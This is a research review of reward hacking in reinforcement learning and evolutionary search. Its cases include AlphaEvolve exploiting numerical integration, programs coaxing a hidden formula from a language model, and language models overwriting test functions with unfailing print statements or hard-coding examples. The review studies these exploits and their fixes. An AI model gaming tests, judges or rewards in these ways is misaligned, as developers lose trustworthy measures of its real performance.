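*Training and Benchmarking Code Generation for Physics-Inspired Animations* (2026) comes closer to the conditions of the prediction. It used reinforcement learning to train models to write programs that animate physical scenes. A vision-language model answered 4 to 12 questions about each video, and its answers determined the reward. To make the judge harder to fool, the researchers combined the answers to all the questions and had several judges vote.

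They then spent about 30 hours per model checking the judge against human opinion. For the model with 7 billion parameters, people agreed with the judge in 88.2% of cases before reinforcement learning and 88.7% after it. If the model had learned to fool the judge, agreement should have fallen. (Agreement was 100% for the original model, before any training, but that may only mean that its failures were obvious. In the one comparison the researchers describe, it didn't produce a playable video.)

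This is decent evidence against widespread gaming of the judge, but it doesn't test the prediction. No simulator calculated the score, so the model had no integration error to exploit. The judge rewarded motion that looked right. A ball that bounced slightly higher than the point it fell from would violate physics, but both the judge and a human reviewer might miss it.

A proper test would take fairly few resources. Researchers could train one model on a simulator with a long time step and another on the same simulator with a short one, then score both models' designs using the short step. If the first model's gains disappeared, that would show it had learned to exploit the simulator.

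### Evolutionary search: AlphaEvolve

The clearest recent cases come from evolutionary search. In AlphaEvolve, a language model repeatedly rewrites programs. An evaluator, usually written by the user, runs and scores each program, and the next round starts from the better ones. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues applied it to 67 mathematical problems, many of them about shapes, packings or functions with some extreme property. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), they report a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited flaws in the set-up instead of finding real solutions.

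Their fullest example is the first problem they tried. The task was to find a function f that makes the ratio

(smallest value of ∫ f(x) f(x + t) dx for t between 0 and 1) ÷ (∫ |f(x)| dx)²

as large as possible. The integral on top measures how much the function overlaps with a copy of itself shifted by t. The researchers let AlphaEvolve propose any function it liked, and their evaluator estimated the integrals numerically.

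This kind of numerical estimate uses the function's height at a limited number of points and relies on the function behaving reasonably between them. For example, a function that is 1 at each of those points and 0 everywhere else has no area under it, but the estimate would be 1. A function can inflate the ratio if the estimate is too high in the numerator or too low in the denominator. Georgiev and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve always ended up with a highly irregular function that exploited the integration method and got an impossibly high score. Mathematicians had already proved that the ratio cannot exceed 0.411, so any higher score must be false, but this check isn't available for a problem without a known limit.

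They write that if they tried the problem again, they would allow only bounded step functions with steps of a fixed width. A computer can integrate these exactly, which leaves no error to exploit. They did not rerun this problem, but the restriction worked on four related ones, where AlphaEvolve improved on every earlier bound it tried to beat.

Another weakness arises when an evaluator checks a condition only at certain points, although it must hold everywhere. In one problem, functions had to be non-negative beyond some distance from the origin, and a shorter distance scored better. The candidates touched zero at several points without crossing it, and at those points a rounding error can give the wrong sign. Georgiev and colleagues compared a fast evaluator they call leaky, which used ordinary rounded arithmetic, with a slower one that used exact fractions. They name this kind of weakness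 as a source of cheating but don't describe a particular exploit on this problem.

For other problems they built the safeguards in from the start or checked the results afterwards.

| Problem | What a loose check could miss | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting as many spheres as possible around a central one | Tiny overlaps | Accept only a total overlap below about 10⁻²⁰, then prove that an exact arrangement exists nearby |
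| Placing points so that no group of a given size forms a convex polygon | Points so close together, or so nearly in line, that rounding decides the result | Give any such arrangement a score of minus infinity |
| Keeping a polynomial's size nearly constant on a circle | Peaks between the sampled points | Check finished solutions again with more points |
| Moving the largest possible sofa round a corner | A sofa that passes through the wall between one position and the next | Move in very small steps and verify which parts stay inside the corridor throughout |

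The sofa problem is the closest of these to a physics simulator. AlphaEvolve proposed a path, and the evaluator calculated the largest shape that could follow it without leaving the corridor. If the steps were too long, a shape could skip through a wall, just as the soft robots' cells sank into the floor. Georgiev and colleagues found that standard software for intersecting solid shapes accumulated errors and often broke down after thousands of operations, so they represented the sofa as a cloud of points. For a three-dimensional corridor with two turns, AlphaEvolve found a sofa with a rigorously calculated volume of at least 1.81, compared with an estimated 1.77 for the better of two earlier candidates. Because 1.81 is a strict lower bound, the improvement can't come from a gap in the check.

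These safeguards make the mathematics trustworthy, but where the evaluator was sound, we can't tell whether AlphaEvolve would have exploited a loose one. On at least one problem, it didn't exploit a small loophole. The task was to stack blocks so that the top one hangs as far as possible over the edge of a table, and the evaluator tolerated a tiny error in the balance of the upper blocks. AlphaEvolve's program balanced them exactly, though using the tolerance would have gained it almost nothing and the search had run for only a few rounds.

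*Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) describes a similar precaution in a later use of AlphaEvolve. In an example circle problem, the evaluator rejects badly formed answers and can subtract a small penalty when the arithmetic is unstable. In the paper's account, the mathematician is responsible for designing evaluators whose scores reflect the intended mathematics.

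AlphaEvolve is in some ways more like Sims's experiment than any reinforcement learning of a language model is, because both keep the best candidates and vary them. In AlphaEvolve, a language model proposes the variations instead of a random process, but this did not prevent the exploit. The irregular functions exploited numerical integration, as the twitching swimmers did, but they broke no law of physics because the quantity being calculated was purely mathematical. The result therefore supports the environment explanation, but it is not strictly a physical-constraint violation. It is also not a recurrence in language-model reinforcement learning, because nobody trained the model.

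### Is cheating on software tests the same failure?

Someone might object that nothing has disappeared. A coding model's environment is a set of software tests, so when it games the tests it is doing what Sims's creatures did in a physics simulator.

In both simulated physics and language-model training, a program calculates the score, the score differs from what the designer wanted, and selection favours whatever benefits from the difference. *SimHack* (2026), a method for predicting when reward hacking will appear in a training run, shows how little this process depends on the kind of task. It simulates a run by tracking what share of the rollouts for each prompt are correct, hacking or something else, and updating those shares. *SimHack* reports experiments on mathematics and code, but notes that the method could use any other set of categories.

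The history counts against the idea that physics exploits turned into test gaming, because test gaming was already common in artificial evolution alongside them. Lehman and colleagues describe GenProg, a system that evolved repairs for faulty programs and scored them by the tests they passed. Asked to repair a sorting program, it produced one that always returned an empty list, because the tests checked only that the output wasn't out of order. In another experiment, a candidate deleted the files that held the correct answers, after which it and all its rivals got perfect scores. When a limit on processor time was part of the score, GenProg produced programs that slept forever. Language models that game tests are therefore repeating an old failure that was always possible in the environments where they work, rather than replacing physics exploits with a new one.

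The two failures also call for different checks and fixes. Integration and contact errors come from approximating continuous motion, so a designer can shrink them with shorter time steps but seldom remove them. To check whether a design exploits these errors, the designer can rerun it with half the time step and see whether its score holds. A test suite has no equivalent setting, so the designer has to write better tests, keep some hidden, or stop the program from reaching the files that determine its score.

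Searches probably also find the two kinds of exploit in different ways. A creature that twitches a little faster gains a little more energy, so evolution can reach the full exploit through many small improvements. An empty list either passes the test or fails it, so a search has to come across that trick more or less complete. This should be easier for a system that already writes plausible programs than for one that starts from random changes.

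Some cases lie between the two. Georgiev and colleagues also had AlphaEvolve write programs that guessed a hidden mathematical function. A program could pay to question a cheap language model that knew the function and had been told not to reveal it. The programs evolved to phrase their questions so that the model sometimes gave away the formula. The researchers then restricted the model to answering "yes" or "no", which stopped the leak, although many of its answers were still wrong. The questions were within the rules, as the twitches of Sims's swimmers were, but they exploited a weakness in a language model's judgement rather than in an approximation of motion.

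The distinction could become harder to draw if coding agents start working with physics simulators. Cheney's robots got a longer time step by shrinking their bodies, which was a legitimate design choice. An agent with access to the simulator's files could get the same result by editing one number. Its robot would then violate simulated physics because the agent had tampered with its test.

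## Does a single checked reward at the end rule the old patterns out?

Training on mathematics and code involves no simulated physics, but its episodes have many steps, so a model could in principle loop or quit early. The usual explanation for why it doesn't is that the reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, so looping collects no extra reward and quitting early avoids no per-step penalty.

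### What a terminal reward rules out

If the only reward is a 0 or 1 at the end, the expected return without discounting is the probability of passing the check. A boat rewarded only for finishing the race would get 0 for circling in the lagoon, however many targets it hit.

Early exits stop paying too. Without a step cost, quitting and failing both earn 0, so any chance of success makes trying worthwhile.

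This holds only if giving no answer scores the same as giving a wrong one. Suppose a developer who wants fewer false claims gives 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. A model that is right with probability p then earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average by answering, so it earns more by declining whenever p is below one half. The developer may want this behavior from a finished model, but a model that rarely succeeds early in training could learn to decline everything.

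Repetition can also still raise an agent's chance of getting the reward. If the agent may submit answers until one passes, and each guess has a 10% chance, at least one of twenty guesses will pass about 88% of the time. A designer who wanted a reasoned answer would call this gaming, though it isn't a reward loop, because the agent collects the reward only once.

The argument gives no protection at all against physical-constraint violations. A single score for speed was enough to favour Sims's twitching swimmers.

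A terminal reward also doesn't make the check reliable, because hard-coded outputs can still pass the tests. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which measures how often agents with tools exploit such weaknesses, warns that scores can diverge from real competence when the evaluator is exploitable.

### Why DeepSeek avoided learned reward models

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the best-known case of a developer choosing checked rewards. The reward for R1-Zero, the version trained without worked examples, was the sum of two equally weighted, rule-based parts. One part checked the answer, for instance by comparing a final number in a fixed format with the known result. The other checked that the model had put its reasoning between the right tags.

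R1-Zero's developers left learned reward models out of the reasoning tasks, both those that score a finished answer and those that score each step, because they had observed that such models were susceptible to reward hacking during large-scale reinforcement learning. A learned model that scores finished answers also gives its reward only once, so a single reward was evidently not enough to prevent gaming. R1-Zero's reward was given once, which removes the gain from accumulation, and was checked by rule, which makes the score harder to game.

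The protection did not cover all of R1's training. The last stage kept rule-based rewards for reasoning but added learned preference rewards for helpfulness and safety, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated).

### Tool calls that cost nothing

A reward that depends only on the final answer neither encourages nor penalises behaviour that leaves the answer unchanged, so such behaviour can drift. Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, measured this drift in models that solve mathematics problems with a Python interpreter. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models to use the tool, then trained them with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, using only a final-answer reward. On competition problems, the 7-billion-parameter model's tool-call turns rose from 2.2 to 6.8, with a limit of 16.

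Training then continued with a small penalty for tool calls. Each call reduced the reward for a correct answer by 0.05, while a wrong answer still earned −1. The average number of tool-call turns during training fell from 6.83 to 2.77. The table gives the test results for the 7-billion-parameter model, with average tool-call turns in brackets.

| Training | GSM8K, school mathematics (%) | AIME 2024, competition (%) | AIME 2025, competition (%) |
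|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60.71 (1.5) | 10.42 (1.4) | 2.92 (1.5) |
| Reward for the answer only | 92.34 (2.2) | 40.00 (4.5) | 23.33 (8.6) |
| Reward with a price per call | 92.44 (0.3) | 35.83 (2.3) | 24.17 (2.5) |

Most of the extra calls were evidently unnecessary. The only visible loss was on AIME 2024, and it was little more than one problem out of 30.

This is unpenalised behaviour rather than reward gaming, because a call earned nothing by itself and the model became much better at the task it was rewarded for. Zeng and colleagues argue similarly in their theoretical section that a call is worth making when it raises the probability of a correct answer by more than the penalty for the call, relative to the reward. With no penalty, a gain of 0.01 percentage points is enough, and they call the resulting overuse rational.

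Their other evidence that training causes overuse is weaker. They report that models trained on checked rewards average 1.42 calls per easy question, 65% more than the 0.86 for ordinary open models. But one model, ReTool-32B, averages 3.09, and without it the trained models average 0.87.

They also find that tools lower accuracy on easy questions. This fits poorly with the rational account, since a reward for correct answers should then discourage tool calls on those questions. Part of the drop is probably an artefact of how they defined "easy". A question counted as easy if the model got it right in at least half of its attempts without tools, so the sample favours questions on which those attempts happened to go well.

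Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, call the same problem "tool abuse", meaning redundant calls that the model could do about as well without. In their tests, a 3-billion-parameter model that was only prompted to use tools made 0.62 calls per mathematics problem, and one trained with GRPO made 1.13. Most of the increase was on hard problems. On AIME 2024, calls rose from 0.20 to 1.10 and accuracy from 6.7% to 13.3%, while on GSM8K calls rose only from 1.01 to 1.13. The prompted model had been using the interpreter mainly where it needed it least, so much of this increase looks like an improvement.

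The same kind of reward can also reduce tool use. *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* (2025), by Tencent's Youtu-Agent team, describes a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with a code interpreter and no reward for calling it. The model's early programs failed because of missing imports, undefined variables and similar mistakes, and it soon stopped writing code and reasoned in plain text. Zeng and colleagues had taught their models to use the tool before reinforcement learning began, which may explain the difference. If a terminal reward favoured calls for their own sake, tool use should have risen in both studies.

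### Good calls in failed runs

Terminal rewards also cannot distinguish a good step from a bad one in the same run. If an agent calls a tool correctly and then makes an arithmetic mistake, GRPO assigns the same negative advantage to both steps.

*When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) works out when this makes the total credit for tool calls negative. It analyses a multi-turn version of GRPO in which every turn gets its run's final reward and the baseline is the average reward over all turns in the group. The summed advantage on tool-call tokens is then negative exactly when incorrect runs contain more of those tokens per turn than correct ones.

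Suppose three of four runs succeed. Each successful run uses 100 tokens on tool calls, and the failed run uses 200. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each token in a successful run gets an advantage of +0.577 and each token in the failed run gets −1.732. Summed over the tool-call tokens, the advantages are 300 × 0.577 = +173 for the successful runs and 200 × −1.732 = −346 for the failed run. The total is −173, even though most runs succeeded.

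Retries make the imbalance worse. Models tend to call a tool again after a call fails, and these retries are more common in runs that end in a wrong answer. Each retry in those runs adds tokens with a negative advantage, even if the retry itself works. Long failed runs also carry more weight when the trainer averages over all tokens instead of over runs. In the experiments, this weighting turned positive tool credit negative in 73.6% of batches.

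Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, trained this way on mathematics problems, at first became more accurate, but its accuracy then fell below that of a reference model without tools. The share of tool calls that ran successfully also fell, although the model used tools about as often as before. So negative total credit did not make it abandon tools. Advantages are relative, so a negative sum on the sampled calls doesn't by itself make calling a tool less likely than answering directly.

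Their remedy raises the advantages on tool-call tokens until their average is no longer negative, compares runs with and without tools on the same problem, and retrains the model on calls from earlier successful runs. Mean accuracy on six reasoning benchmarks rose by 4.61 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 3.61 points for the 3-billion-parameter one. The original decline made the model worse at earning the reward, so it was not reward gaming. But the decline gives developers a reason to add intermediate rewards, which make a loop possible.

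### How much protection does a cap give?

*Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* shows how a designer can limit this risk. Success earns +1 and failure −1. A run with n valid tool-call turns earns a further

min(1, 0.1n)

and correct formatting earns 0.1. The stated purpose of the cap is to stop the model from repeating meaningless calls for reward.

| Result | Tool-call turns | Reward before formatting |
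|---|---|---|
| Failure | 0 | −1 |
| Failure | 10 or more | 0 |
| Success | 0 | 1 |
| Success | 10 or more | 2 |

A failed run can earn at most 0.1, even with full credit for calls and formatting. A successful run with no calls earns at least 1, so a failed run can never outscore it by making tool calls.

This guarantee is weaker than it appears, because the model chooses how to proceed while success is still uncertain. Suppose it succeeds 90% of the time without tools and only 45% of the time if it makes ten calls. Working without tools earns 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 on average, and making ten calls earns 0.45 × 2 + 0.55 × 0 = 0.9, so the model gets more reward by making the calls even though it fails more often. With the full tool reward, ten calls raise the average reward as long as they lower the success rate by less than 50 percentage points.

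On problems that the model can't solve, only the tool reward differs between runs. If four failed runs make 1, 2, 5 and 10 tool calls, their rewards are −0.9, −0.8, −0.5 and 0, and the run with ten calls is 0.55 above the mean. Training then reinforces making more calls even though they didn't solve the problem.

The recipe therefore also fades the tool reward out, to half strength after 100 training steps and to nothing after 200. At half strength, the reward for ten calls can make up for a loss of up to 25 percentage points in success. The researchers added the fade because, with a plain tool-call reward, the model learned to use the interpreter but its runs became so long that it ran out of context before it could submit an answer, and accuracy fell.

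That result shows the reward loop recurring in research training, since each call earned reward and the extra calls displaced the answer. If the trial already had the cap, only the first ten calls were part of the loop, and something else must explain the growth beyond them.

### Did designers see gaming first?

*One Policy Is Enough* (2026) reports a more extreme case, from training a 7-billion-parameter model to use chemistry tools. One version of the reward measured how many of the required calls the model made and did not penalize other calls. After 100 training steps, the model made 18.33 calls per question, compared with an average of 3.15 in the reference solutions. Half of the calls were to a tool the model had already used, and 97% of episodes reached the call limit without an answer.

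This is clearly reward gaming, but not quite a reward loop, because the model was rewarded for covering the required calls and earned nothing more by repeating one. It made calls indiscriminately because wrong ones carried no penalty. Bounding the reward did not prevent this, but adding a term for precision did. With that term, the model stayed within 0.1 of the reference number of calls and always finished. The case is partly artificial, because the researchers left out the fine-tuning that usually comes before reinforcement learning so that any flaw in the reward would show.

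*S1-VL* (2026) reports the opposite failure in training a scientific model that handles images and text. The model got a perfect tool score if it made no calls, and it learned never to make any. The developers then gave zero calls a score of 0 and one call the full score, with a penalty that grows from the second call onward. This fixed the collapse, but it makes exactly one call the best choice even for a problem that needs none. The collapse resembles the behavior of classical agents that avoided a penalty by doing as little as possible, although the cause was a badly designed score rather than a constant penalty per step.

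*OpenReward* (2025) uses a gate instead of a cap. It trains a model to judge long answers using search tools, and it rewards tool use only when the final judgment is correct. The model searched too much when the researchers removed the gate, and too little when they rewarded only the final judgment.

In *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026) make the case for giving some calls no reward. They trained agents for airline customer service. Their first reward gave 1 for a call that exactly matched a required action and 0.3 for a read-only call, such as looking up a booking. After analysing 5,952 runs, they cut the 0.3 to zero because read-only calls were about equally common in runs that passed and runs that failed.

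In principle, an agent could have exploited the first version by repeating lookups. Over the maximum of 40 turns, lookups alone could have earned 12 points. Duplicates carried a penalty of 0.2, but the agent could have searched for a different flight each time. Modecrua and colleagues report no such loop. Their method compares each turn's reward with the rewards of other runs at the same turn, so a lookup gains little if the other runs are also looking things up. In failed runs, the penalty for the outcome outweighed any remaining gain, and training discouraged lookups.

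They report that their larger model's pass rate was up to 14 percentage points lower with dense rewards than with terminal rewards (54% compared with 68%). But they attribute about 70% of that gap to a lower learning rate, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of dense rewards themselves.

| Rule | What prompted it |
|---|---|
| Cap the tool reward (*Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins*) | Anticipated gaming |
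| Fade the tool reward out (same recipe) | Observed: longer runs and falling accuracy |
| Charge for unneeded calls (*One Policy Is Enough*) | Observed in a test meant to expose flaws |
| Give no score for zero calls (*S1-VL*) | Observed while training the model |
| Reward tools only after a correct judgment (*OpenReward*) | Anticipated, then confirmed by removing the gate |
| Pay nothing for lookups (Modecrua and colleagues) | Statistics on passing and failing runs, not gaming |

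So some of these rules are responses to real failures. By 2025 the failures were common enough that *Proof-of-Use* (2025), a paper on agents that research questions with search tools, named them "tool-call hacking". A developer who adopts a cap in advance may never see the behaviour it prevents, so the absence of a loop in that developer's training doesn't show whether the model would have looped without the cap.

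### Partial credit returns

A reward of 0 or 1 works well when a model sometimes succeeds. On a long task, the model may fail every time, and GRPO then provides no training signal from that group of attempts. Developers who train agents for such tasks have begun to add partial credit.

*Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, describes how this worked for Agents-A1, a 35-billion-parameter agent. The developers trained specialist models for different kinds of task, then taught one model to imitate them. To train the tool-calling specialist, they chose 64 hard tasks that the model often narrowly failed. A language model judged each run against a *rubric*, a list of criteria for a good run.

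The rubric score is the share of criteria met. It affects only failed runs:

advantage = outcome advantage + 0.5 × rubric advantage, if the run failed

The trainer computes the rubric advantage by comparing only failed runs with one another, because successful runs already meet every criterion.

Suppose one of eight runs succeeds. Its advantage is +2.65, and each failure starts at −0.38. If one failure meets more criteria than the other six, which tie, its rubric advantage is +2.45, and its total is −0.38 + 1.22 = +0.85. Training then reinforces a failed run, though less than the successful one. In a group of eight, no failure can have a higher total than a success under this formula. But if all eight fail, the outcome term is zero, and which runs training reinforces depends only on the rubric.

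An agent still can't gain by repeating itself, because meeting a criterion twice doesn't raise the share of criteria met. But the design gives up the rule-based check. When every run fails, an agent can get a positive advantage by meeting the easy criteria or by persuading the judge that it has.

*Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) identifies this weakness in its own rewards. One reward relies partly on a language model to judge whether an agent has followed a good procedure, such as repeatedly fixing and retesting its work. An agent could satisfy that criterion by running the same test command several times. The paper therefore adds automatic checks for repeated commands and commands that do nothing. A step that fails these checks loses 1 and a step that passes gains nothing, so an agent can't build up reward by passing them repeatedly. Because the checks can only lower the reward, they give the agent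 some incentive to take fewer steps, as the Clip rule does for mathematical steps.

Agents-A1 brings back an explicit step penalty for its search specialist. A language model judges whether the final answer is correct, and the agent may make up to 300 tool calls. The first rounds of searching are not penalized, but each later round increases the penalty. Repeated queries and page visits incur a separate small penalty, up to a limit. The developers present both penalties as ways to make searching efficient, not as a response to gaming.

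As they describe it, the penalty for extra rounds applies whether or not the agent finds the answer. Suppose each extra round reduced the reward by 0.01 and a correct answer earned 1. Another 30 rounds would be worthwhile only if they raised the chance of success by more than 30 percentage points, and an agent that expected a smaller improvement would do better to stop. Applying the penalty only to correct answers, as Zeng and colleagues did, would remove the gain from failing quickly.

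## Does pretraining keep models away from the old exploits?

The form of the reward determines how a behaviour is scored, but training can reinforce only what the model tries. Unlike most of the classical agents, a language model starts with habits learned from an enormous amount of human writing. These habits may not be enough to keep it from doing something as odd as circling a lagoon for points.

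The idea that pretraining keeps models away from the old exploits combines three claims. The rarity claim is that a pretrained model almost never does anything aimless or bizarre, so training never gets the chance to reinforce it. The restraint claim is that a KL penalty keeps the model close to its starting behaviour. The understanding claim is that the model understands what the task is for and therefore does what the designer meant. Any of these could be true without the others. For instance, a model might often stumble on an exploit even though it understands that nobody wants it.

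An agent with random weights has none of these protections. If it has four possible moves, it initially chooses each about a quarter of the time, so it tries any given sequence of four moves about once in 256 attempts, even if the sequence is pointless. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview from the AI safety institute MIRI, describes simple early algorithms as finding high-scoring behaviours "more or less by accident".

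### The odds of stumbling on an exploit

Suppose a behaviour has probability p in each rollout. If the rollouts are independent and p stays the same, the chance that the behaviour appears at least once in N rollouts is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

The experiments behind *SimHack* give a realistic value for N. By default, each training step used 16 attempts at each of 16 programming problems, or 256 rollouts, so a 200-step run contains 51,200 rollouts.

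| Probability per rollout | Chance in one group of 16 | Chance in one step (256) | Chance in 200 steps (51,200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% | 23% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.16% | 2.5% | 99.4% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.016% | 0.26% | 40% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0016% | 0.026% | 5% |

So the rarity claim depends on exactly how rare the behaviour is. Someone who read a thousand sample responses would probably miss a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000, but it will almost certainly appear in a short training run. A behaviour that occurs once in a million will probably not appear in one such run, but it almost certainly would in a hundred times as many rollouts.

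A model that uses an exploit once won't necessarily keep using it, but GRPO strongly reinforces a lone success. If one rollout in a group of 16 passes by using an exploit and the other 15 fail, its advantage is +3.87. If seven of the others pass honestly, its advantage falls to +1, and if all of them do, it falls to zero. Honest successes therefore protect a model from learning an exploit that earns the same reward as an honest solution.

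Pretraining doesn't protect a model from an exploit that earns more than solving the task. If 15 rollouts solve the task for a reward of 1 and one rollout finds a loop worth 2, the loop's advantage is +3.87 again. A reward loop can outscore good work, as the boat's loop did in the lagoon, whereas tampering with a test can only match a correct solution because a pass is the maximum reward.

Counting rollouts can also understate how much a model explores. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) let models play a series of text games with a memory that lasted from one game to the next. The models that cheated often needed several games, with wins and losses, before they found the exploit, all within one long attempt and without any training. After a first hack, the rate of hacking was substantially higher than the overall rate, a pattern described as addictive in the paper's heading. But the rate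 would also be higher if some attempts were prone to hacking from the start, so this is weak evidence that one hack causes the next.

The rarity of an exploit protects best when the exploit earns nothing until it is complete. Otherwise, training can build it up gradually. When every extra step earns reward, for example, a solution with one unnecessary sentence scores higher than one without it. Language models often write unnecessary sentences, and training can then lengthen the padding a little at a time. This may be why solutions full of emoji appeared after only one pass through the data, even though a model would be unlikely to start with one.

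An odd habit also grew in this way in production models. According to MIRI's retelling of OpenAI's explanation, a reward model meant to give ChatGPT a "Nerdy" persona scored responses higher if they mentioned goblins and similar creatures. The trained models learned to mention them, and OpenAI fine-tuned new models on their outputs, which spread the habit further. This isn't one of the classical patterns, but it is bizarre, and pretraining did not prevent it, though a single mention of a goblin is not very unlikely to begin with.

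### Does the starting rate predict the takeover?

If rarity protects models from exploits, then exploits that are rarer at the start of training should take over later. *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a post by Prime Intellect, a company that offers hosted training, tested this using single words as exploits. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct wrote stories about an ancient forest, and the reward included a hidden bonus for one word. Each word had its own training run of 100 steps, with 128 responses per step.

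The last column below compares the results with a simple model in which the odds of using the word, p ÷ (1 − p), grow by 25% at every step. That rate was chosen for this report to fit the two more common words.

| Rewarded word | Share of stories before training | Steps until half the stories used it | Steps if the odds grew by 25% each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 19 |
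| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 24 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 | 26 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 | 29 |

The starting rate matters in this experiment. Prime Intellect says that the relationship flattens below 1%, but its numbers mostly show it steepening. "Tuesday" was half as common as "copper" and needed at least 55 more steps. A likely reason is that a batch without the word cannot reinforce its use, and at a starting rate of 0.16% only about one batch in five contains it.

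The smallest rates are very uncertain, though. All the starting rates in the post are multiples of 1 in 640. If the researchers sampled 640 stories, "Tuesday" appeared in one of them, "copper" in two and "ocean" in three.

Prime Intellect's conclusion that there is "no rarity floor", meaning that no exploit is too rare for training to find, goes well beyond its evidence. The rarest word in its experiment should have appeared about 20 times in 12,800 responses even if the model had learned nothing, so the experiment didn't test any behavior with a probability near one in a million. A single word is also far easier to produce by chance than a strategy that takes dozens of unusual choices in a row.

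*SimHack* cites this work and appears to reach the opposite result. It covers 325 GRPO runs with Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B on LeetCode programming problems. In most runs, the model could write its own version of the function that tests its code. In the rest, it could pass by hard-coding the examples printed in the problem. The researchers recorded the *onset*, the first step at which at least half of the rollouts were hacks. They found that a model with a higher initial hacking rate could take substantially longer to reach onset than a model with a lower one.

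The two results are compatible because how soon a behaviour becomes common depends on its growth rate as well as its starting rate. Under the simple model above, a behaviour that starts at 10% and grows by 5% per step takes 45 steps to reach half of all rollouts, while one that starts at 1% and grows by 25% per step takes 21. Prime Intellect kept the model and the task fixed and changed only the word, so differences in the starting rate had a clear effect. *SimHack* compared models that also differed in other ways, such as how well they could solve the problems honestly, which can outweigh a tenfold difference in the starting rate.

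Both sources show that conditions other than the starting rate affect how quickly the behavior takes over. Prime Intellect kept the same hidden word, "silver", and varied how the openly stated task was scored. The word took over after 77 steps when the model could gradually improve at the task, after 38 when the task was almost impossible, and after 47 when the model could do it perfectly from the start. Perfect work didn't prevent the takeover because the bonus was added to the full score. The reward from a loop would also be added on top of a full score.

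In *SimHack*, all the following changes altered the onset for the same starting model:

- The onset came earlier when training began with easy problems, perhaps because honest solutions were scarce by the time the hard problems arrived.
- Raising the number of rollouts per problem from 16 to as many as 64 could bring it forward. This result is less telling than it sounds, because each step then contained up to four times as many rollouts, and the onset is measured in steps.
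- Lowering the learning rate probably prevented the takeover. *SimHack* assigns the final step as the onset of any run in which hacks never reach half of the rollouts. For the recipe with the lower rate, the median onset in five runs predicted the median in five others without any error, which would be odd unless all of them had received that default.

Chance also affects when hacking begins. Across eight recipes, the median onset in five runs differed from the median in five more runs of the same recipe by an average of 23.5%. So a low hacking rate before training is informative, but a developer can't tell from it whether or when hacking will take over.

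### An exploit that began as a good habit

The models in *SimHack* come from a family that had already been through reinforcement learning on checked answers, so earlier training might have taught them to look for loopholes. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, avoided this problem by choosing two models from late 2024, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which they describe as the last generation before such training became routine. They gave the models LeetCode problems and let them overwrite the function that ran the tests, but did not prompt them to do so.

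From the first step, the models rewrote the tests in a large share of the rollouts. Most of these attempts failed because the new tests contained real checks that the model's own solution could not pass. The models then spent about 15 steps mostly trying to solve the problems. After about step 25, they went back to rewriting the tests, this time replacing the checks with print statements that could not fail. Both models followed this sequence with all five random seeds. By the end, Phi-4-mini hacked 99.9% of the test problems and Llama 78.9%.

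The early attempts that Wu and Tang call failed hacking may have been innocent. Programmers often write tests to go with their code, and a model trained on their code will do the same. A test with genuine checks is good practice, but it becomes an exploit once the checks are gone. If this reading is right, pretraining supplied most of the exploit by teaching the model to write tests, and the model only had to leave out the checks.

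Whether and when the models returned to hacking depended on how much reward they could earn by solving the problems. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept finding correct solutions and never returned to hacking, but the weaker Llama did return. Wu and Tang also limited how many correct solutions could count towards each update. The lower the limit, the sooner both models returned to hacking. This fits how GRPO works, since a successful exploit gets a smaller advantage when more of the other rollouts pass.

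### What a KL penalty holds back

Wu and Tang's training included a KL penalty with a weight of 0.001, and so did most of the *SimHack* runs. It did not stop the hacking. A penalty of that size would not be expected to, as a short calculation shows. Raising a behaviour from probability p to near certainty adds at least ln(1/p) to the KL divergence, so a penalty with weight β costs at least

β × ln(1/p)

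For a behaviour that starts at 1 in 10,000, ln(1/p) is 9.2. With a weight of 0.001, the minimum penalty is 0.009, while passing the tests earned 3 points. Even for a behaviour that starts at one in a million, the minimum penalty is only 0.014. The penalty grows with the logarithm of the rarity, so it is only slightly larger for a bizarre behaviour than for an unusual one.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tried a weight of 0.05. They trained Qwen3-4B on medium and hard LeetCode problems. The grader accepted any test function the model wrote, as long as it ran without an error. The results below are for the system prompt used in training, which described the model as an expert Python programmer.

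| Training | Problems solved (%) | Hacking (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0 | 0.0 |
| GRPO without a penalty | 45.4 | 49.8 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 40.7 | 0.0 |
| GRPO with the KL penalty applied under the default prompt | 44.2 | 0.2 |

The stronger penalty eliminated the hacking but also removed about two thirds of the improvement in accuracy. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the penalty works largely by preventing useful change. That is plausible, but the accuracy figures are noisy. The score for GRPO without a penalty has a spread of ±6.3 points, which is larger than the 4.7-point drop that the penalty appears to cause. When they tested the models without a system prompt, unpenalised GRPO solved no more problems than the untrained model, so there was no improvement for the penalty to remove.

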